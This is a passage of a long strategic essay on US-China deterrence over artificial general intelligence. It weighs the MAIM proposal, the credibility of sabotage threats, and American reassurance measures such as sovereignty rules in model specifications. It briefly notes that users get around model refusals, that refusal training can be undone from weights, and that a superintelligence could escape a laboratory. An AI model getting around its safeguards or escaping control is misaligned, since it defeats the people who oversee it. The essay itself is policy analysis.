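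Leaders also underestimate the other side's stake. In 1941 many Japanese leaders expected the United States to fight after Pearl Harbor but settle after a limited war, because they thought it had too little at stake in East Asia to make an all-out effort. Jervis adds that American leaders hardly considered that Japan might expect this, because their own determination seemed so obvious to them.

People also treat losses differently from gains, which a calculation of averages ignores. In an experiment published in 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92 percent chose it because it gave them some hope of losing nothing. Leaders who see decline as certain may likewise gamble on a war at a lower p than the rule suggests.

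Loss aversion could affect both countries. The United States has held primacy for decades and might fight harder to keep it than another country would to gain it. The same would be true of the Chinese Communist Party and its monopoly on power. Taiwan is a less clear case, because the People's Republic has never governed the island but its leaders describe it as something that others took from China.

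L also depends on whether it measures the country's loss or the leader's. If an American AGI would cost China 30 points but its leader expected his colleagues to remove and imprison him over the defeat, his own L might be 80, which would lower his threshold from 0.72 to about 0.27. Losing a war could bring him the same punishment, though, which would be a reason to hold back. An American president, who can expect a safe retirement, would have little personal reason to set L higher than the country's loss.

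Finally, AI could reduce the losses from war for whichever country has better defences. Powell found that a missile shield would make the United States more willing to press its interests in a crisis, which would raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the country unless the shield was extremely effective. In the worked example, if AI defences halved US losses from war, the risk of war the United States would accept would roughly double, from 2.5 to 5 percent.

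### What past crises suggest about stakes

The rule ignores a government's reputation, so a leader who has bluffed before gets the same estimate as one who has always carried out his threats. The political scientist Daryl Press defended this choice in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin, and over Cuba. He found that they mostly considered whether the opponent had the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. They paid little attention to whether the opponent had kept its word.

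Press's most striking case is Berlin. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, and later made further demands he did not enforce. Press found that American and British leaders still took Soviet threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. If reputation decided credibility, they should have stopped believing Khrushchev.

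If Press is right, China's failure to enforce an earlier red line would not make its threats over AGI less credible. American officials would judge those threats by what China could do now and how much it had to lose. But Press relied on a small number of crises, and Jervis had warned two decades earlier that scholars knew remarkably little about how reputations form. Past conduct may matter more when the new dispute closely resembles an old one. A government that had threatened to sabotage one AI project and then backed down might find it harder to make a credible threat against the next.

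Other research has examined what nuclear weapons add to a threat. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to preserve the existing situation, from compellence, which aims to change it. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellence using a dataset of more than 200 military threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001. They found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get their way than states without them. They explain that carrying out a nuclear threat would have severe consequences for the attacker, and the issue in dispute is seldom important enough to justify them.

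A Chinese demand that the United States shut down an AI project already under way would be compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings suggest that China's nuclear weapons would do little to help it succeed. Those weapons would do more to discourage American retaliation after a non-nuclear attack, since nuclear weapons are better suited to protecting their owner than to coercing others. An attacker gains more from a way to disable the project, which raises q in the rule, than from a larger nuclear arsenal.

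The evidence is mixed. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covers 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises and finds that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Kroenig thinks superiority helps by increasing resolve, because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one. He also finds some evidence that political stakes affect the result. Preble and Ruiz's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the case for seeking superiority.

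Under Kroenig's argument, the United States would have a lower W than China because its arsenal is much larger. But in the worked example, American leaders would have to expect to lose only 30 points in a war, less than a third of China's loss, for their threshold to fall to the Chinese level. That would be very optimistic, since hundreds of Chinese warheads can reach American cities.

None of these studies includes an attack by one nuclear power on another's most valuable technology. The nearest precedent is the American debate in the early 1960s about attacking China's nuclear programme. The United States risked much less then than either country would today, because China could not yet strike back with nuclear weapons, but Presidents Kennedy and Johnson still decided not to attack.

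## Whose threat against an AI project would be believed

American laboratories lead in AI, so China currently has more reason to threaten an American project than the United States has to threaten a Chinese one. If a Chinese laboratory pulled ahead, the roles would reverse. Either way, officials in the threatened country would judge the threat by how much the other side's leaders expected to lose by doing nothing, and whether an attack would prevent that loss.

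### The three claims behind MAIM

The MAIM proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang depends on leaders in both countries seeing the other's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They explain that under MAIM a state would disrupt a dangerous project before it could hurt that state, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack afterwards. The United States has tried to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons in much the same way. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do.

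Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the country making the threat:

1. China will expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
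3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it will then carry out the sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will give way if it does. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds.

Delaney counts China as "disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power or if China stops being a great power, but these are very different losses. The Party governed a poor and weak country for decades after 1949, so it might survive the loss of great-power status. A leader who expected China to lose only that status would have much less reason to risk a war than one who expected to be overthrown.

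Delaney notes that the same logic could apply if the roles were reversed, but the 70 percent figure probably would not. For the United States, the equivalent loss would be the end of its self-government or of its status as a great power. American officials usually describe a much smaller loss, which is coming second to China.

### Would Chinese leaders expect to lose everything?

The argument that China's threats against an American AI project would be believed starts with AI that improves itself, which could turn a small American lead into a large one. The United States could then hold back Chinese AI while building up its own economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival's ordinary military advantages are harmful but bearable, whereas a country with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely.

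Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this. Delaney points out that even an elaborate attempt to disable China's missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection on the AGI race reaches a similar conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Chinese leaders can't test which side is right, and even if they think the chance of losing their deterrent is small, it may still frighten them badly.

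Even a dominant United States might leave the Party in power. Delaney distinguishes being able to defeat China from being able to do so with little loss. A confrontation would divert resources from a booming American economy, and any surviving Chinese missiles could put American cities at risk. This would only partly reassure Chinese leaders, because they would have to trust every later president to show the same restraint, and the United States has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

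Leaders also have to believe that superintelligence is coming, and Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore watch American laboratories closely and still be caught by surprise, because spies can learn what a laboratory has built more easily than how the technology will change the balance of power.

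Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. They are probably right about the agencies. China's minister of state security has already named two American models as signs of a disruptive advance in hacking. But an agency can prepare to attack a data centre even if nobody expects superintelligence. Xi Jinping and a few colleagues would decide whether to risk nuclear war, and China's conduct so far suggests that they do not expect an American AGI to determine their fate within a year or two.

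Delaney's 70 percent chance that Chinese leaders expect disempowerment therefore looks high for today's leadership. If it is 30 percent instead, and Delaney's other figures stay the same, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from 25 to about 11 percent. The argument's chance of holding could rise again quickly. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable, and Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be in the early stages of self-improvement, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI.

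### Would China carry out the threat?

Even if China's leaders expected American domination, they would attack only if they were also willing to risk war, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially since an attack could fail. Even a cyberattack could be dangerous, since the first Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons.

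How believable the threat is depends on what China threatens to do. The possible actions range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to open military attack, and Delaney thinks China is much less likely to choose the more violent ones. Most observers could easily imagine a Chinese cyberattack on an AI company, since Chinese hackers already break into American networks. But a cyberattack that ruined two weeks of work would not protect the Party. An open attack might cause a longer delay, but it could also start the war that China's leaders want to avoid, and losing that war could bring down the Party.

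Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so delaying American work by the six months in Delaney's definition would almost close the gap if Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed. They probably couldn't, because the United States would have strong reason to sabotage them in return.

China might also think it could keep up more safely by stealing American AI models. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers store their models in files, which China could probably steal if it wanted to. A Chinese leader who expected to copy each American model within weeks would have little reason to attack the laboratory that made it. But Delaney notes that China has fewer chips to run the models on, so it could fall behind even with the same AI.

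#### Hidden sabotage

Secret sabotage would carry less risk of retaliation but would be less useful as a threat. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iranian engineers replaced broken machines for months before outside researchers identified the worm in 2010. The sabotage delayed Iran's programme, but it was unlikely to pressure Iran into meeting a demand while Iran thought its equipment was faulty.

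Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who did it, because developers will fear that a risky project might fail. That could work once everyone expected sabotage. An American company that had never been sabotaged might look for bugs, hire more security staff and try again. China would have to claim responsibility, at least privately, to use the damage as pressure, and would then face the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

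#### When to attack

China would also have to decide when the United States had gone too far. Suppose AI did 60 percent of the research at an American laboratory in January, 70 percent in March and 80 percent in May. The United States could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, although the total change might be enormous. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

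Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, where a huge number of AIs build the next generation without people. They concede that a threat to attack any country that reached "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. Their line is clearer, but a laboratory could stay just short of it by having a few employees approve the AIs' decisions.

They also argue that threats can work without an exact limit. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which would probably enter NATO airspace more often if Russia were sure nobody would shoot at them. In both cases, though, the threatened country knows the act would be hostile, while engineers who train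 an AI model think they are doing their jobs.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a bias toward the status quo, in which governments treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Rendall and colleagues share their doubt that threats of such strikes would be believed, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes follow strategic needs. They point out that in 1930 it would have sounded absurd that two countries could keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other.

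Attitudes did change, but governments had Hiroshima and Nagasaki to learn from. AI has not yet produced an equally convincing demonstration of its dangers, so a Chinese threat made tomorrow would probably not be believed. The time China had to change that would depend on how fast AI improved itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from superintelligence, has argued that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. Over several months, China could make its threat more believable by starting with minor sabotage and explaining why, but in a few weeks its leaders would barely have time to agree on what was happening.

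A Chinese threat to attack American data centres would be far easier to believe during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime. Delaney thinks an attack on American AI would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun, because the attacker would already be suffering most of the consequences. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

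### Would the United States give way?

A country may believe a threat against its AI programme and still refuse to give in. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a country would lose its programme if it gave in, and essentially the same thing if it refused and the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack never came or did not work. Giving in would be better only if the attack was likely to cause further harm, such as a wider war.

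China faced a threat of this kind in 1969, after fighting broke out on its border with the Soviet Union. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to border talks. But they kept their nuclear programme, and China had tested two nuclear weapons in September.

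Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The United States might spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research. If it hardened them and refused to negotiate despite several warnings, China would also learn something about American intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying the threat to the most dangerous methods, so that a laboratory could avoid sabotage by developing AI more safely.

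This narrower demand partly addresses the objection from Rehman and colleagues, because an American company that gave up fully automated research could keep the rest of its business. But it would still be a major concession. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies plan to automate their research, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year or a month. A president who agreed to give up automated research would want to be sure that China was not secretly pursuing it.

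Delaney leans toward thinking that the United States would give way. Dominance through AI is not a priority for the American public, but avoiding a nuclear war would become one if people thought war was likely. A settlement in which both countries remained important powers would also meet most American goals. But a president might look weak by giving in, and officials might dismiss the threat as a bluff because China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that had few consequences. Wildeford and Delaney add that public pressure could push a president either way, including toward a settlement that the United States should refuse.

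A bluff would be especially hard to recognise in a dispute over AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its networks. Both could therefore expect to win and see no reason to back down.

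Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could try to discourage China from making the threat by committing itself to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, strengthening its defences and making its progress harder for China to judge. But the threat of massive retaliation would raise the same doubts as the Chinese threat, because China would question whether an American president would risk Los Angeles over a data centre in Texas.

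Each government's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do, so Delaney's three probabilities are not fully independent. If Beijing expected fierce retaliation, it would be less likely to attack. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, it might never race openly. Delaney accepts this and treats the probabilities as only largely independent, so the 25 percent figure is a rough guide.

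### An American threat against a Chinese project

Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, proposed in August 2026 that Washington run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He worried that China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. He wanted the government to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. At an event a week later, he suggested that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

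Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous of these options and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

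News reports of the proposal focused on the bombing, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and said this would push technological competition toward a hot war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

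The proposal is weak evidence of what the US government would do, because Stokes no longer works for it. An exercise involving serving officials would be stronger evidence. It could help them choose targets and agree on who gives the orders, which would make an attack more likely to work. It might also convince them that no attack was worth the risk. RAND already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants face a crisis over advanced AI, with someone playing the national security adviser. But players may accept a risk of war in a game that they would reject in office.

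The United States would also need to know which project to threaten. Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming more important to Beijing's AI policy but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He recommends tracking the resources devoted to AGI and the performance of the best models. Without that information, American officials might threaten a project that nobody in China regarded as a bid for dominance.

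#### Whether the loss of primacy would be enough

A wish to remain the world's most powerful country would probably not make an American threat of open attack believable. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. President Truman refused. Fifteen years later the United States also decided against attacking China's nuclear programme. Both times it accepted a loss of position to avoid war with an opponent much less able to retaliate than China is today.

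In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power, but he could point to missiles that would soon be able to destroy American cities at a few minutes' notice. He also chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to fight. The crisis suggests that American leaders will take great risks over a visible military danger close to home, which a Chinese model with better test scores would not appear to be.

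American chip controls come closest to Kennedy's blockade. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains behind the best AI hardware for months or years. Chinese leaders can easily believe a threat to tighten the controls, because Washington has already tightened them several times. The controls carry a much smaller risk of war than bombing, so a president could justify them even if only primacy was at stake. But a Chinese laboratory about to build AGI would already have its chips, so new restrictions might come too late to stop it.

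American leaders' threats against a Chinese AGI project would be much easier to believe if the AGI threatened their nuclear deterrent. Suppose the US Navy discovered that China had begun to track American missile submarines, and traced the breakthrough to an AI project. The president could then say that the country's survival was in danger, and Chinese officials, knowing what their AI had achieved, would have good reason to think he meant it.

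| Threat | By China, against an American project | By the United States, against a Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding materials or equipment | Believable, because China has used its control of rare earths as leverage in trade disputes | Very believable, because the United States already restricts chips |
| Hidden sabotage | Believable, but hard to use as pressure without admitting responsibility | Believable, with the same difficulty |
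| Open attack without nuclear weapons | Hard to believe unless Party leaders expect to lose power or their nuclear deterrent | Hard to believe unless the nuclear deterrent or self-government is in danger |
| Nuclear attack | Almost impossible to believe | Almost impossible to believe |

Chinese and American leaders differ most in what would make their threats of open attack believable. An American AGI could frighten Party leaders through the risk of subversion, even if it didn't threaten China's nuclear weapons. American leaders have much less to fear from subversion. Chinese leaders could therefore be willing to attack sooner than American leaders would, if they believed an American AGI could overthrow them. There is still little evidence that they believe this.

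### What is left of MAIM if the stakes differ

A threat to attack one country's AI project can deter that country even if the two rivals have unequal stakes. If the United States is ahead, only China has to be frightened enough to attack. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted both countries to hold back, which requires each to believe the other's threat.

Suppose American leaders believe a Chinese threat and stop their laboratories from automating AI research. If Chinese laboratories continue, they may catch up within about seven months and then pull ahead. The United States would then have to make the same threat to China. Chinese leaders might ignore it if they thought Americans feared only losing their lead as a world power. American leaders who foresaw this would have little reason to stop, even though they believed China's threat.

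Delaney's method can show how much this weakens the argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 percent chance that American leaders would expect near-total disempowerment from a Chinese superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance that each later step holds. The argument would then have about an 11 percent chance of holding in the American direction, compared with Delaney's 25 percent in the Chinese direction. If the two were independent, the chance that both held would be under 3 percent. The true figure would be higher, because a frightening breakthrough would alarm both governments, but on these numbers it could not exceed 11 percent.

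China might offer to hold back in exchange for American restraint. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. A threat by the more frightened side could then lead to a bargain that restrained both. American leaders would agree because China had stopped too, and they would not need to convince anyone that they were willing to go to war over primacy.

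Losing control of AI would endanger both countries more equally. If a superintelligence escaped from a laboratory in California, people in Shanghai and Chicago could suffer the same fate. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even America's allies would have reason to object to a reckless project, and this part of their argument holds even though Chinese and American stakes differ. But a government would be hard to believe if it threatened to attack a rival's project because superintelligence was uncontrollable while racing to build one itself. Its threat would be much more credible if it first slowed its own laboratories.

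Russia's threat might be the most believable. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, since it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China and no realistic prospect of building AGI a few months after the United States. It would still have reasons to attack after an agreement between Washington and Beijing if both kept moving toward superintelligence and left it behind.

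## Whether a leading state can lower what its rival stands to lose

British submarines carry enough nuclear warheads to destroy America's largest cities, but American leaders do not worry about them because they do not expect Britain to attack. Chinese leaders might likewise fear an American AGI less if they believed Washington would not use it to end the Party's rule or China's independence. Strategists use the term "reassurance" for steps that convince a rival it will not be harmed if it holds back.

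Patell and Guest proposed in February 2026 that the United States reassure its rivals by demonstrating restraint. By restraint they mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if American AI made doing so easy. Their term for what rivals fear is "trampling".

### How much Beijing would have to believe

Reassurance makes a loss less likely but doesn't reduce its size. In the earlier worked example, Chinese leaders who stood to lose everything would attack if they put the chance of that loss above about 22 percent. If they were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, they would hold back only when at least about 78 percent confident that it would not trample them, which is a lot of confidence to have in a rival.

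If Chinese leaders saw only a 40 percent chance of the United States becoming dominant, they would hold back even if they thought a dominant America was slightly more likely than not to trample their interests. Much of Patell and Guest's case depends on such doubts. They concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a government that was sure America would become dominant and act with hostility.

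### Four ways to make a promise costly

Anyone can promise restraint, so a promise is more convincing if it involves some loss for the country making it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the United States would take the loss and whether its later conduct would change the size of that loss. The examples here apply their scheme to AI.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Weakness |
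|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | The president publicly vows to respect China's sovereignty, and would lose face by attacking | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | It spends heavily on making AI models obey their rules | A government that planned to attack would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | It agrees to fund foreign inspectors every year | A government that planned to attack would pay too |
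| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | It puts AI chips in a country that could seize them | Domination might be worth more than the chips |

Sunk costs are a poor way for a government to show Beijing that it is restrained. A restrained government and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a Chinese attack while building AGI, but the aggressive one would gain more from avoiding it because it would expect to dominate China afterwards. It would therefore pay at least as much as the restrained government to look harmless, so Beijing could learn nothing from the spending.

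Putting chips in escrow, with a third country holding them as security, would give the United States a direct reason to keep its word. It could still use the chips remotely for ordinary work, but if it attacked China, the host country could destroy them. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal but doubt that anyone could determine the right amount to put in escrow. If AGI made the American economy many times larger, a trillion dollars' worth of chips might be a small sacrifice. A sufficiently powerful United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike China and the host country at the same moment.

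### Taking the option away

The United States could go further and make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them no matter who gives the order. It could also build weapons with physical limits, such as a missile that disables itself on entering Chinese airspace or a weapon that fires only after someone else has attacked.

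Limits on location are easier to build and agree on than a ban on striking first. The missile only has to determine its position, while a weapon that waits for an attack has to detect one, and both governments would have reasons to interfere with that detection. An American general might fake a Chinese attack to unlock the weapon, or a Chinese hacker might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

Guarantees about AI itself would be even harder to give. A model that helps biologists and engineers could also help invent a better submarine detector, which the US navy could then use without any AI. A model with safety limits might help build a successor without them. Beijing would also need proof that the United States had no powerful AI in a secret data centre, which would require Chinese inspectors to track much of America's computing power.

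### Power shifts and intentions change

All of these measures face two obstacles. The first is that, according to bargaining theory, a shift in power can make a rising state's promises worthless. Sanctions, lost trade and angry allies restrain the United States today, but they might hardly matter to a country with a decisive advantage. The second is that intentions change, because voters replace presidents and presidents change their minds. Patell and Guest add that officials who have never held a decisive advantage cannot easily show how they would behave with one.

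A simple game shows how much a possible change of intentions can weaken reassurance. The United States first sends a signal of restraint. China sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to trample China. Even if the signal works perfectly, so that China knows today's American government is restrained, that government may have turned aggressive by the time it has to choose. China will wait only if the chance of this is no greater than its loss from a preventive conflict divided by its loss from being trampled.

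If China would lose 10 points in a conflict and 100 points by being trampled, its leaders would accept up to a 10 percent chance that the Americans would change. This limit is lower than the 22 percent in the earlier example because in this game an attack always works. If an attack might fail, they would have more reason to wait.

The United States would therefore find it much harder to reassure China about a long lead than a short one. Suppose Chinese leaders trusted the current president but thought each successor had a one in ten chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one of the next two successors would be aggressive is 19 percent, which is below the 22 percent limit, but for the next three it is 27 percent, which is above it. If China expected to build its own AGI within a year, its leaders would have to trust only whoever held office during that year.

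### Writing sovereignty into the rules for AI models

One of the more practical proposals, from Patell and Guest, is to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already accepted that principle in the United Nations Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China.

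A developer might write rules requiring its models to refuse to help anyone overthrow a foreign government or disable its armed forces in a surprise attack. It would then train the models to follow the rules, usually by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers that do. The government could adopt the same rules for its own AI, have auditors watch for changes, restrict access to any version without the rules, and require a public process to amend the rules.

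Beijing would have some reason to take this seriously. Chinese researchers could test the public models themselves. Removing the rule openly would warn China, and removing it secretly would involve engineers who might object or leak. A determined president could still remove it, but would face delay and embarrassment.

The reasons for disbelief are stronger. The Pentagon could use a version that no outsider had tested. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even when developers sincerely want a model to refuse, users often find ways around its refusals. A model that declined to plan a coup in Beijing might also still help improve a sensor that tracked Chinese submarines, because the request didn't mention China.

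The two governments would also disagree about what sovereignty means. A Chinese security official would see an American chatbot that told students about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as interference in China's affairs, and no American company could promise to prevent such answers without accepting Chinese censorship. Beijing also considers Taiwan part of China, so a rule that satisfied Beijing might prevent American AI from helping to defend the island. A narrower ban on using AI to plan first strikes would be easier to agree on, but it would not cover the subversion that Party leaders seem to fear most.

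A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike could make such a rule harder to ignore, but it would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by American forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

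### American assurances since 2020

The United States has told China many times that it does not want to overthrow the Party, but in 2020 its message was close to the opposite. Xinhua's *Fact check on Pompeo's speech* (2020) accused Secretary of State Mike Pompeo of attacking the Party's leadership and trying to divide the Party from the Chinese people. Sixteen months after the speech, President Biden told Xi Jinping at a virtual summit that the United States did not seek to change China's system or start a new Cold War. Chinese officials came to call these two statements and three related ones the "five assurances".

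Secretary of State Antony Blinken repeated some of these promises in a May 2022 speech. In the same speech, he called China the most serious long-term challenge to the international order, DW's *China rejects Blinken speech as 'smear'* (2022) reported. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin responded to the promise of peaceful relations with "we will wait and see", according to CGTN (2022).

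China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave a fuller answer that June in *Reality Check* (2022), where it accused Washington of "full-blown containment and suppression". It told the United States to act on the five assurances, China Daily reported. The ministry also rejected the American distinction between the Party and the people. In the bilingual text printed in China Daily's *真相在此!美国对华认知的21个谬误*, it argued that attempts to separate the two revealed American "animosity against China's system and path".

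American officials could say that the October 2022 chip controls were consistent with leaving China's political system alone, but Beijing disagreed. The Diplomat (2024) says the "right to development" in Xi's red lines refers, in this context, to China's access to cutting-edge technology such as semiconductors and AI.

Biden repeated the assurances when he met Xi in Lima in November 2024, and added that the United States did not use its Taiwan policy to compete with China, according to China Daily (2024). Xi replied that it was important to "match words with actions" and warned that failing to do so would undermine trust, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Lowy Institute interpreted this as frustration with Biden and a warning to the incoming Trump administration, which had abandoned many international agreements in its first term.

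The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 says that the United States wants good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. Four months later China's minister of state security still wrote that hostile forces had never stopped trying to westernise China.

Beijing has a reason to sound unconvinced, since admitting that it feels safe would weaken its bargaining position. Its officials also found it useful to quote the assurances back to Washington, which suggests that a government is hurt slightly when it seems to break a public promise. But the promises did not persuade Beijing to overlook what the United States was doing. Believing them also required much less trust than believing a promise about AGI would, because the United States had no obvious means of changing China's system when Biden said it did not seek to.

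Chinese leaders can also look at what happened to others who relied on American goodwill. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 American and allied air strikes helped rebels overthrow him.

An easy first step for Washington would be to stop talking about AI "dominance". Patell and Guest think that consistent official language can slightly improve a rival's view of American intentions, and the present language probably worsens it. Fear of catastrophic AI risks put the subject at the top of the agenda for September's summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but neither government reported a promise about how it would use AGI.

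### What China could offer the United States

If China pulled ahead, it would have to calm different fears. American leaders talk mainly about losing their country's position and allies, and a Chinese promise not to overthrow the US government would do little to ease either fear.

China could address America's fear for its allies by promising not to use AGI to coerce Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. A promise alone would not persuade Washington. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. By 2018, American officials were reporting missiles there. Beijing says it has a right to defend its own territory, but many Americans regard this as a broken promise. China could offer something more visible, such as keeping landing ships and missile units away from the Taiwan Strait, which satellites could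 verify. That would be a major concession, because China wants to keep the threat of force against Taiwan.

Losses in trade and technology would be easier to reduce. China could guarantee supplies of rare earths, or let American companies use its AGI on the same terms as Chinese ones. If China published the model's weights, the United States could run the system on its own chips, and it has far more of them than China does. An American president who expected to have the same AI within weeks would have little reason to bomb a Chinese laboratory.

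Primacy is harder to protect, because two countries cannot both be the most powerful. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might lead China to negotiate, but it would also confirm the Chinese belief that the United States uses its lead to hold others back.

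A temporary agreement might suit both countries better. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If both slowed down for a few years while the United States was ahead, the United States would keep its lead for that time, China would avoid a sudden jump in American power, and neither would have to promise anything about who would lead after the agreement ended.

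### Objections to restraint

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would protect the United States, since even a war that America won would probably do the country extreme harm. This is their reply to Americans who would call restraint a concession to an adversary. The United States would give up only the ability to trample its rivals, and it made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The argument is good as long as the United States promises its rivals only survival. Beijing might demand more, such as an end to arms sales to Taiwan, and Patell and Guest admit that better ways of making promises could also help rivals extract unreasonable ones.

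A related objection is that companies, not the government, are building AGI. But the government could buy the technology or take closer control of it, and Beijing may already assume that it has. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

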